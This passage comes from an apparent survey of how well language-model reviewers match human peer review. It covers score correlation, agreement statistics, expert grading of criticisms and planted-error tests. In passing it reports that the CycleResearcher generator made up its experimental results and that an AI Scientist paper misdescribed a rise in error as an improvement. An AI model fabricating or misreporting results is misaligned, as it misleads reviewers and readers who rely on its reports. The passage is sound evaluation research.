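Other evidence suggests that CycleReviewer does more than guess the average score. Weng and colleagues plotted its scores and found roughly the same spread as in the human scores. Random scores with that spread would produce the same plot but a much larger error, so the spread and the low error together suggest that CycleReviewer's scores agree with those of human reviewers.

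CycleReviewer's decisions are stronger evidence than its scores. They matched the conference's decisions on 74.24% of papers, compared with 75.40% for individual experts. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 for acceptances and the F1 for rejections, was 73.99. GPT-4o, prompted with the AI Scientist's review system, was right on 52.58% of papers and had a macro F1 of 34.51, almost exactly what a critic with the same accuracy would get by giving every paper the same verdict.

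The experts' 75.40% is not comparable with the NeurIPS committees' 0.66, because those committees worked independently, whereas ICLR's chairs could see the experts' scores when making their decisions. This gives the experts an advantage over CycleReviewer. But CycleReviewer had trained on papers and reviews from the same year of the same conference, so the test does not show how well it would perform at another venue or in a later year.

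### Correlation when the reviewers are noisy

Correlation does not reward a critic for giving every paper the same score, because constant scores don't correlate with anything. It is also unaffected by errors that shift or stretch the whole scale, so it is suitable for checking how the critic ranks papers but not whether a 6 from the critic is equivalent to a 6 from a reviewer.

Noise in the human scores lowers the correlation, however, and can make a good critic look poor. Suppose that a critic's score correlates at 0.15 with that of a single reviewer, and that two reviewers correlate at 0.14, as Baumann and colleagues found in their sample of ICLR 2026 papers. A correlation of 0.15 looks close to worthless. But a reviewer's score is itself only a rough guide to the reviewers' consensus, meaning the average that a very large number of them would give. If their private opinions are independent,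 a single reviewer correlates with the consensus at √0.14, or about 0.37. The critic's correlation with the consensus is then:

*r*(critic, consensus) = *r*(critic, reviewer) / √*r*(reviewer, reviewer) = 0.15 / 0.37 ≈ 0.40

By this estimate, the critic's scores correlate slightly better with the consensus than one human reviewer's scores do. Both correlations are weak, since a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation.

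The Stanford reviewer also matches a human reviewer, but the same correction puts its correlation with the consensus much higher, at about 0.66.

The correction assumes that the reviewers' private opinions are unrelated to each other and to the critic's mistakes. This fails if some reviewers wrote their reviews with a language model, because the critic may share those reviews' errors. A detector suggested that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were written this way. The correction also assumes that both correlations come from the same papers and the same kind of reviewer. Using the correlation of 0.18 that Baumann and colleagues found across all ICLR 2026 papers lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 0.35. A consensus also includes any bias that reviewers share, so a high correlation with it does not guarantee that the critic is right.

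Dividing by a small number also magnifies sampling error. If the 0.15 came from one pair of scores for each of 60 papers, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.39. The correction would widen that interval to between about −0.3 and just above 1, which covers almost every plausible correlation.

### Score comparisons from 2026

Four studies from 2026 compared newer models with human reviewers, and their results seem to conflict. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) reports the largest score inflation. It used 50 random submissions to ICLR 2026, in the unrevised versions that reviewers had read. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and the open models Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both gave 7.9. The study also covers 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, but the inflation figures come from ICLR alone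 because the journal's reviewers give no numerical scores and it publishes only accepted papers.

Subtracting 2.5 points would largely correct GPT-5's inflated scores, and its ranking of papers would still be useful. Its scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score, and they separated accepted from rejected papers by 0.87 points, compared with 1.53 for the human reviewers. Recalibration would not help the other two models, because their scores had little or no correlation with the human average (−0.01 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen). Llama also gave rejected papers a slightly higher average score than accepted ones.

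Fichtl and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an average of nearly four reviewers, which may explain why their correlation of 0.62 is much higher than the Stanford reviewer's 0.42. If single reviewers correlate with each other at about 0.2, a correlation of 0.62 with that average corresponds to about 0.4 with one reviewer. The 95% confidence interval around 0.62 is also wide, from about 0.41 to 0.77, because the sample was only 50 papers.

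Score inflation varies by model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers above the human average by 1.50 points at ICLR 2023, 1.81 at ICLR 2025 and 2.43 at NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point below the human average at both ICLR conferences. Nearly all the models stated more confidence than human reviewers did, including some that gave low scores, so a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its scores can be trusted.

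An average gap can hide large errors that cancel out. Li and colleagues found that models tended to overrate weaker submissions, and a critic that also underrates strong ones could have an average gap of zero. The gaps were often larger in machine-learning systems and causal reasoning than in neuroscience and reinforcement learning. Unlike a uniform gap, these differences change the ranking, so a system that uses such a critic to choose among ideas from several fields would favour ideas from some fields over equally good ideas from others.

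*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested whether models can make finer distinctions. The study used 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as oral presentations, the conference's highest category. The three groups were matched by topic. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, without web search. All three gave accepted papers significantly higher scores than rejected ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude each gave accepted papers a median score of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, the same as the human reviewers. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6.

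None of the models separated oral papers from posters. Each model's median score was the same for both groups, while the human medians were 6.5 for oral papers and 5.33 for posters. The study's design explains part of this difference. Each paper's human score was an average of several reviews, so it could fall between the steps of the scale, while each model gave one score. The conference also used the human scores in deciding which papers became oral presentations. An independent group of reviewers might not have made the same choices either, given how little the 2021 NeurIPS committees agreed on featured papers.

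The PDFs in this study originally showed the conference's decision, which Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez removed before running the models. The presence of the decision suggests that the accepted papers were final versions, produced after the authors had responded to reviewers. If so, the models had an easier task than reviewers who read the original submissions. The very small p-values for accepted against rejected papers are evidence that a difference exists, but they don't measure how often a model would correctly choose between an accepted and a rejected paper.

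The largest of the four studies uses a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, a benchmark of reviewing behaviour, compared human reviews with 11,000 reviews that five models generated for 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. Alpha compares the disagreement among scores for the same paper with the disagreement expected by chance, as if someone had shuffled the scores across papers:

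*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Żurawicki and colleagues use a version for ordered categories, which does not assume that the step from 3 to 5 equals the step from 6 to 8. Alpha can also be used when papers have different numbers of reviewers. Unlike correlation, it falls when a critic ranks papers correctly but scores them all too high.

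Human reviewers had an alpha of 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. With detailed instructions for each conference, the models scored as follows:

| Reviewer | Alpha, ICLR | Alpha, NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| OpenReviewer | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

OpenReviewer, the only one of the five models that was trained on reviews, came close to the human figures with just 8 billion parameters. Alpha alone cannot show whether the models with low values put papers in the wrong order or used the rating scale differently. Żurawicki and colleagues also found that the models' ratings varied less than human ones and were too positive, so the low values are probably due in part to how the models used the scale.

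How a study calculates alpha can also matter. If someone adds one model's score to four human scores for the same paper, six of the ten possible pairs involve only humans. Agreement among the humans would then raise alpha even if the model's scores were poor.

### Why the studies disagree

Results for OpenAI's models show how far apart the four studies seem to be:

| Study | Accepted papers in the sample | Result |
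|---|---|---|
| Fichtl and colleagues | 42% | GPT-5 scores 2.5 points above human reviewers |
| Żurawicki and colleagues | 50% | GPT-5 agrees with humans slightly better than they agree with each other |
| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | 67% | GPT-5.4 has the same medians as humans for accepted and rejected papers |
| Li and colleagues, ICLR 2025 | 75% | GPT-5.4 scores 0.54 points below human reviewers |

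The mix of papers explains part of this. Models use a narrower range of scores than human reviewers do, so a model that gives most papers about a 6 will look generous on a weak sample and harsh on a strong one. Fichtl and colleagues drew papers at random, and most had been rejected. Li and colleagues took equal numbers of rejected papers, posters, spotlights and oral presentations from ICLR 2025, so three quarters of their papers had been accepted. The same effect appears within a single study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, in which GPT-5.4 and Claude scored rejected papers and posters about as human reviewers did but scored oral papers lower.

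The prompt probably matters too. GPT-5 is unlikely to have scored papers 2.5 points too high in PRAIB, because it reached a human level of alpha there. The PRAIB prompt gave the exact rating labels each conference used that year. Fichtl and colleagues had the model fill in the review form one field at a time, each building on the earlier ones, so early praise could carry through to the final score. The Automated Reviewer's strictness also changed sharply when its developers added one sentence to the prompt.

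Given the same instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored papers higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude did, so the claim that language models inflate scores is too general. Some models may also have been trained on the older papers and their reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez avoided this by choosing models whose training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submission period. The Automated Reviewer dropped only three points between older and newer papers, so prior exposure is unlikely to explain the large differences.

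A developer therefore cannot take a correction from any of these studies and apply it elsewhere. Subtracting 2.5 points would help with GPT-5 in Fichtl and colleagues' set-up but do harm in PRAIB's. The correction has to come from comparing the critic's scores with human scores on the kind of paper the critic will judge, using the same model and prompt.

### From human-written to generated papers

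All these tests use conference papers written mostly by people. A developer who applies the results to generated papers has to assume that the critic makes the same kinds of mistake on both. That assumption may not hold. In human papers, clear writing and a full set of experiments often go together with careful work, so a critic can do fairly well by rewarding them. But a language model can write fluently about an experiment that failed. One paper by the AI Scientist described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement. Few human authors would make that mistake, so a test on their papers cannot show whether a critic would catch it.

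Weng and colleagues had three experts in language processing score ten papers by the AI Scientist and ten by CycleResearcher, the generator that had trained on CycleReviewer's scores. The experts gave the AI Scientist's papers an average of 3.6 and CycleResearcher's 4.8. CycleReviewer gave ten papers by the AI Scientist an average of 4.31. Its average for CycleResearcher's papers was 5.36 without selection and 7.02 when it picked the best of 100 papers.

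The critic and the experts agreed on which generator was better, but the critic's scores were too high for both. The critic had also selected the ten CycleResearcher papers. If it picked the best of 100, its scores were about 2.2 points too high, far more than its average error of 0.9 on human papers. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the experts spent only about half an hour on each paper. CycleReviewer also scored CycleResearcher's unselected papers higher on average than 955 preprints by human researchers (5.36 against 5.24), although CycleResearcher had made up its results.

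The AI Scientist's three workshop submissions were a more realistic test. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that the organisers of the ICLR 2025 workshop had given permission, and that the reviewers knew some of the 43 papers were machine-written but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the developers withdrew it as planned. The other two submissions fell short of the threshold.

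One paper's acceptance shows that the system can produce work that passes review at a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate, but not how often it would do so, because people chose the best candidates at each stage. For the accepted paper, they picked one of 25 ideas, then one of eight experimental runs and one of 24 write-ups. The developers' own reviewers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

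The test provides even less evidence about the critic. The recalibrated Automated Reviewer passed only the paper that the human reviewers favoured, but a critic that passed one of the three papers at random would have done the same a third of the time.

The successful paper also shows the limits of using human reviewers as the reference, since a critic that agreed perfectly with them would have made the same mistakes. When the developers examined the paper's code, they found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, which could make the results unreliable and which nobody could have seen from the manuscript. The paper also described its method unclearly, so readers might think it applied to the network's hidden states when it actually applied to the input embeddings. One workshop reviewer misread it this way and gave the paper a 7.

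The AI Scientist's developers plot the critic's scores against the release dates of the underlying models to show that the papers improve as the models do. They find a clear upward trend (*R*² = 0.517, *p* < 0.00001), with release date accounting for about half of the variation in the plotted scores. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that the research improved. Newer models also write better, and a critic that reads only the text may reward that. Each point averages only three or six papers. The points also come from two versions of the AI Scientist, so changes to the system may account for some of the rise.

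The supplement includes one informal check on whether the critic ranks generators correctly. After reading papers from an earlier version of the system, the developers judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the best ones and GPT-4o the second best, and they say that the critic's scores support this. The critic gave Claude the highest average score in all three research areas and placed the weakest model, Llama 3.1, far behind. But it scored DeepSeek Coder above GPT-4o in two of the three areas, by 2.63 to 2.60 and by 2.81 to 2.67. The critic can apparently detect large differences between generators, but it did not consistently match the developers' judgment on smaller ones.

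## Checking whether the written criticisms are correct and useful

A critic can give a paper the right score for the wrong reasons. It might mark down a weak paper for leaving out a comparison that is in the appendix, and miss an error that makes the main result meaningless. The score would still match the human reviewers' scores, but an author who followed the review would leave the error uncorrected.

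A language model can match human reviewers' scores while finding almost no errors. In the PRAIB benchmark, the small model OpenReviewer agreed with human scores almost as closely as human reviewers agreed with each other. But in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 30 recent preprints, and OpenReviewer caught fewer than 3% of them. This does not make its scores worthless, because human reviewers also miss many planted errors.

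Researchers check the text of reviews in three main ways. They ask experts to grade each criticism, have readers compare whole reviews without knowing who wrote them, or plant errors in papers and see whether the critic finds them.

### Experts grade each criticism

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from up to three of the journal's own reviews of each paper and from reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models read the same early version of the manuscript as the human reviewers. They could also open the supplementary files and code, and search the web.

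The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

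| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more important. Only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant lead over the best human on the combined measure.

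Some of that lead may come from the instructions. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support each with quotations. Human reviewers had no such limit or template and averaged nearly nine criticisms, so a few minor remarks could lower their percentage. The comparison was also not blind, because the scientists had to say which AI reviewers matched the best human.

The scientists also disagreed with each other more than the raw figures suggest. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 80% agreement because they judged most criticisms correct. Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide differences between reviewers rather than create them, so a shared bias for or against AI reviews would be a more serious problem.

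About 26% of the models' criticisms were objections that no human reviewer had made to the same part of the paper. Of these, 81.8% were correct, about the same as for the other AI criticisms, though somewhat fewer were highly significant. One model covered 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human reviewer covered 26%. The models repeated each other much more than people did, with matching criticisms in 21% of cross-reviewer pairs for models and 3% for people.

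The scientists' comments identified 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, raised in 54 of 260 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing all the details needed to reproduce its analysis, but the expert explained that CERN collaborations keep this material internal and are not expected to release it. Another 46 comments concerned demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 concerned information that the critic had wrongly called missing. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for doing so.

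The comments also described strengths, especially in checking statistics and reading code. When reviewing a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that a reader could not tell which version of the method had been run. The expert praised the comparison and admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long.

### Automating the experts' judgement

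Expert grading is too slow to repeat for every new model, so the same team built PeerReview Bench, in which a language model grades the criticisms of 78 papers. Precision is the share of a critic's points that the grader considers fully positive. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive points that the critic also makes. Among 12 models limited to five points per paper, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a precision of 75.5%, a recall of 38.4% and an F1 of 50.9%.

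The limit of five points accounts for some of the low recall. When the team let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 points, its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% and its F1 from 41.4% to 58.6%, with no loss of precision. Recall also doesn't count valid problems that the human reviewers missed. Since one human reviewer makes only about a quarter of the points another makes, a human would probably have low recall on this benchmark too.

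The precision figures need more caution, because the automated grader seems much more lenient than the experts towards two of the three models. The experts found 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, but its precision on the benchmark is 88.9%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure rises from 53.1% to 75.5%, while for Gemini 3.0 Pro it barely changes, from 50.2% to 53.4%. The three models stay in the same order. In tests, automated graders had agreed with experts on individual questions about as often as experts agreed with each other, but a grader can apparently do that and still be too lenient overall.

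### Readers compare whole reviews

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, chose human reviews that would be hard to beat. The reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The sample contains 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026 and covers statistical, mathematical and qualitative research.

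Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had web search and a prompt written for the model. GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, first listed the topics relevant to each paper without seeing the reviews, then compared the human and AI reviews on those topics.

*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) compared AI and human reviews in pairs. Three former journal editors, who did not know that a model had written one review in each pair, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, and GPT-5.5 chose it every time. The AI reviews made about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources.

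The editors' verdict is the most informative, because language models can favour text written by other models. But the editors made only thirty judgements, so even if these were all independent, their true rate of preference could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. King and Worthington also tested whether length or style explained the AI reviews' advantage. The advantage remained when the human reviews were of similar length, and also when a model had rewritten the human reviews in AI style.

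This is good evidence that a recent model can write more helpful comments on a draft than a well-paid expert. It is weaker evidence about other uses of peer review. rapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive and constructive, and tells them not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, or how well AI reviews help editors decide what to publish. A judge comparing two reviews may also fail to notice a serious flaw that neither mentions.

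The low rate of incorrect claims seems to contradict the 45 scientists' finding that the models were wrong more often than the best human reviewers. King and Worthington used a newer model, which may explain much of the difference. They also checked each claim against the manuscript, which may miss objections that fit the text but ignore normal practice in the field.

King and Worthington summarise two other comparisons from 2026, which had opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which reviews came from a model. They rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right because the studies measured different things, and an editor can prefer a clear, well-organised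 review even if it makes fewer distinct points.

The largest trial in actual use took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review. The trial shows that a conference can produce AI reviews for every paper, but not that the reviews are good. According to a comparison by Zubeldia and colleagues, the trial's evaluation planted errors in machine-learning papers and included human evaluation, but did not measure false alarms on unaltered papers.

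### Planted errors

Researchers can test a critic by planting a known error in a finished paper and checking whether the critic's review mentions it. The changes in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) include raising a speed-up from 2.25× to 2.5× in one place but not in the results, and changing a description of separate training and test data so that the paper uses the same data for both.

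People are not good at finding such errors. In trials described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. In an experiment at a machine-learning conference, cited in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), human reviewers identified an inserted flaw in only one of 79 reviews.

The best models now do far better, at least on clinical trials. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues tested 15 models on manuscripts from a 2008 experiment, in which 607 human reviewers had found about 27% of the errors. They added trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error, in case the models had memorised the old manuscripts. The Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*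 (Гоменюк, 2026) gives average detection rates from 53% to 99%. According to the Polish report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (Geekweek Interia), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors overall and up to 99% in the newer papers. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain its success.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, reports much lower detection rates. Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Rust's team used types of error that recur in clinical trials, such as faulty randomisation, which a reviewer can check for one by one. Hamroun's flaws were specific to each field, which probably made them harder to anticipate. The two studies also used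 different models, and two of Hamroun's four were open-weight.

Hamroun also had the models review the unaltered articles. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection, although every article had already passed a journal's review. That does not prove the criticisms wrong, because published papers contain mistakes too. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker to find them in published AI papers. The differences between models are more informative, since one recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. A critic that recommends major revision for every article cannot use that verdict to separate a sound paper from a flawed one, even if its written review sometimes identifies the flaw.

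### What critics catch and what they miss

Zubeldia and colleagues measured how error detection depends on the model, the prompt and the type of error. They planted 357 errors of three severity levels in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They tested each of three general-purpose models with a one-sentence request for a referee report and, separately, with a 978-line prompt. They also introduced Skepthical, a system that retrieves cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to check numbers. The table gives the share of errors found in the astrophysics papers.

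| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
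| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

The long prompt helped Gemini and Claude considerably but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5. Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to catch, since a critic without access to the cited paper can only rely on memory. Retrieving the papers gave Skepthical a large advantage in astrophysics but not in machine learning, where the models' memory of the literature seemed better. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 81% of all errors and Skepthical found 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

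Unlike many such tests, this one also counted false alarms on unaltered copies. The false-alarm rate was below 10% for most systems, and mathematical objections were the main source. But the count left out points open to interpretation, so it would miss many of the unreasonable demands that bothered the 45 scientists.

Missing information is harder to notice than a visible mistake. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as changing it. GPT-5.5, the best system, then caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, which help readers rule out selective reporting, and no system noted that they were missing.

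A model that finds more errors can also make more comments that need checking. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors but made 512 comments. Some of the other comments may describe real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked them, so the test doesn't measure precision.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics catch the errors that matter most. A model first mapped how the claims, evidence and methods in each of 257 machine-learning papers depended on each other. The team then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claims and treated closer ones as more serious. The team's own critic reads a paper three times before writing its review. Across four reviews of each paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of the advantage came from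 its underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4. All the critics generally did worse on contradictions further from the main claims.

The critics performed much worse on real mistakes. When Teo and colleagues tested them on papers withdrawn from arXiv by their authors because of errors, Teo's critic identified the stated error in 16% of cases, or a similar problem in 26%. The figures for the AI Scientist's reviewer were 9% and 14%.

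Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones because inserting them can leave visible signs. People who read 50 of the planted contradictions rated 34% as not fitting the surrounding sentences. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, and some withdrawal notes were too vague to match confidently to a criticism. Newer models would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4, but a high score on planted errors does not show how many real errors a critic will find.

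A critic can also detect an error but leave it out of its review. *ProReviewer* tested several critics on 115 papers with one planted error each, and counted an error as caught only if the review listed it as a weakness. The ProReviewer system did best, catching 27%. Some of the errors counted as missed appeared in its working log, but an author who saw only the final review would not learn of them.

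### Feedback and selection need different tests

Claude Opus 4.8's reviews won every comparison judged by GPT-5.5 in King and Worthington's study, but the model caught only 52 of the 100 errors in Litvak's test. Although the studies used different fields and prompts, the same model can easily produce both results. Human reviewers find perhaps a quarter to a third of planted errors, so a critic that finds half can be more useful than a person and still miss many serious flaws.

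For feedback, the most relevant measure is the share of criticisms that experts in the field judge correct and worth acting on. Authors benefit from every real problem a critic finds, even if it misses others, and they can ignore a bad suggestion. An automated generator may be less able to recognise a bad suggestion, so this share matters even more when no person reads the review. Blind comparisons add evidence about whether people find the whole review helpful.

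Mathematics offers some early evidence on whether the feedback improves papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes that many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting them. An AI check found an error requiring changes to a central claim in 5.95% of 656 arXiv papers from before August 2026, and in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September, which is only two papers. The drop is consistent with authors correcting mistakes before posting. But if they use models similar to the one doing the check, the rate would fall even if the errors that such models miss were as common as before.

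Planted errors are the more relevant test when a critic is used to select papers, because one missed flaw can make the chosen paper worthless. Suppose that half of a generator's papers contain a decisive flaw, and that a critic rejects a paper only when it finds the flaw. If the critic catches 60.5% of the flaws, the best rate in Hamroun's study, 28% of the papers that pass are still flawed. If it catches 17.0%, the worst rate, 45% are. A system that then picks the most impressive result may be even more likely to choose a flawed paper, because an undetected error can make a result look impressive.

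Detecting a flaw helps selection only if it also lowers the paper's score or changes the decision. Developers can test this by having the critic score the original and altered versions of the same paper. They also need to count false alarms on sound papers, because a critic could otherwise pass by objecting to everything.

Even a careful reader may be unable to find some flaws in generated research from the manuscript alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a test in which auditors looked for hidden methodological failures in AI-produced research. With only the manuscript, they were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set. With records of how the system had done the work, they were right 81.5% of the time. A developer who uses a critic to select generated papers should therefore give it the code and logs, and put some of the errors used to test the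 critic in those files.

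## Judging ideas before anyone has tested them

A system that generates research has to decide which ideas to pursue before it has any results, as FARS's evaluation agent did with research proposals. A critic at this stage has to predict whether a method will work, because it cannot yet compare claims with evidence. It also has to judge novelty against a literature that the proposal covers only in part. Feasibility depends on the time, money and skills of whoever runs the project, which may not be described in the proposal.

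Experts find it hard to judge untested ideas too. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) had 79 researchers review short proposals for new ways of prompting language models. To measure agreement, they split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked how often the other group's scores agreed. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparable figures for finished papers were 66.0% at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024.

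The reviewers seem to have agreed least about feasibility. Individual reviewers' feasibility scores for one set of 49 model-written proposals had a standard deviation of 1.88, and each proposal had about 2.2 reviewers on average. If reviewers' scores had nothing to do with the proposal, the averages for each proposal would have a standard deviation of 1.88 / √2.2, or about 1.27, which is what Si and colleagues found. For novelty, the same calculation gives 1.19 and the actual figure was 1.39, so reviewers shared at least some judgement. They also gave feasibility almost no weight in their overall scores, which correlated at 0.10 with feasibility and 0.85 with excitement.

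### Scientists rate ideas based on their own papers

The largest test of critics on untested ideas comes from the University of Chicago. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers, because few people would know those problems better.

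The team started with 121,640 preprints, 68% in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. A model extracted each paper's central puzzle, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. The team removed any background that revealed those hypotheses, then had 26 language models propose their own. Each author received five of the models' hypotheses that differed as much as possible and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

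The team invited 112,101 scientists. Only 6,749 (about 6%) took part, but they resembled the others in seniority, productivity and earlier use of AI. After a comprehension test and checks for careless answers, the study had 25,139 complete sets of ratings from 5,259 participants. Participants were asked to judge novelty by what an idea added to the background supplied, so an idea could score 9 even if someone had published it years earlier.

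Bao and colleagues then gave the same instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. In some runs, the prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses to convey that person's outlook. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on novelty, feasibility or probability. Most of the models' scores fell slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling the models to use the extremes raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

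A correlation of 0.35 is within the range for two conference reviewers of the same paper, 0.14 to 0.41. Generally only one scientist rated each idea, so nobody knows how closely a second would have agreed. The 0.35 correlation also pools ratings from thousands of people with different standards, which lowers it even if a critic ranks each person's five ideas correctly.

Comparing two ideas that the same scientist rated avoids the problem of differing standards. Bao and colleagues set aside 5,000 such pairs, left out ties, and counted how often each critic preferred the idea that the scientist had rated higher:

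| Critic | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading public reward models | 47–51% | 50–53% | 51–55% |
| Three prompted models, scoring each idea separately | 30–43% | 36–41% | 43–55% |
| The same three models, asked which idea is better | 53–61% | 56–59% | 60–61% |
| Bao and colleagues' general critic, by field | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |
| Their biology critic, on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
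| Their social-science critic, on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The reward models, which other developers had trained to predict people's general preferences, performed close to chance. Prompted models often did worse because they gave both ideas the same score and so picked no winner. Asking directly which idea was better avoided these ties and raised the best results to 61%, but the answers changed when Bao and colleagues swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the question. Simpler measures of novelty, such as how few phrases an idea shares with its background, were also near chance.

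### Training a critic on the ratings

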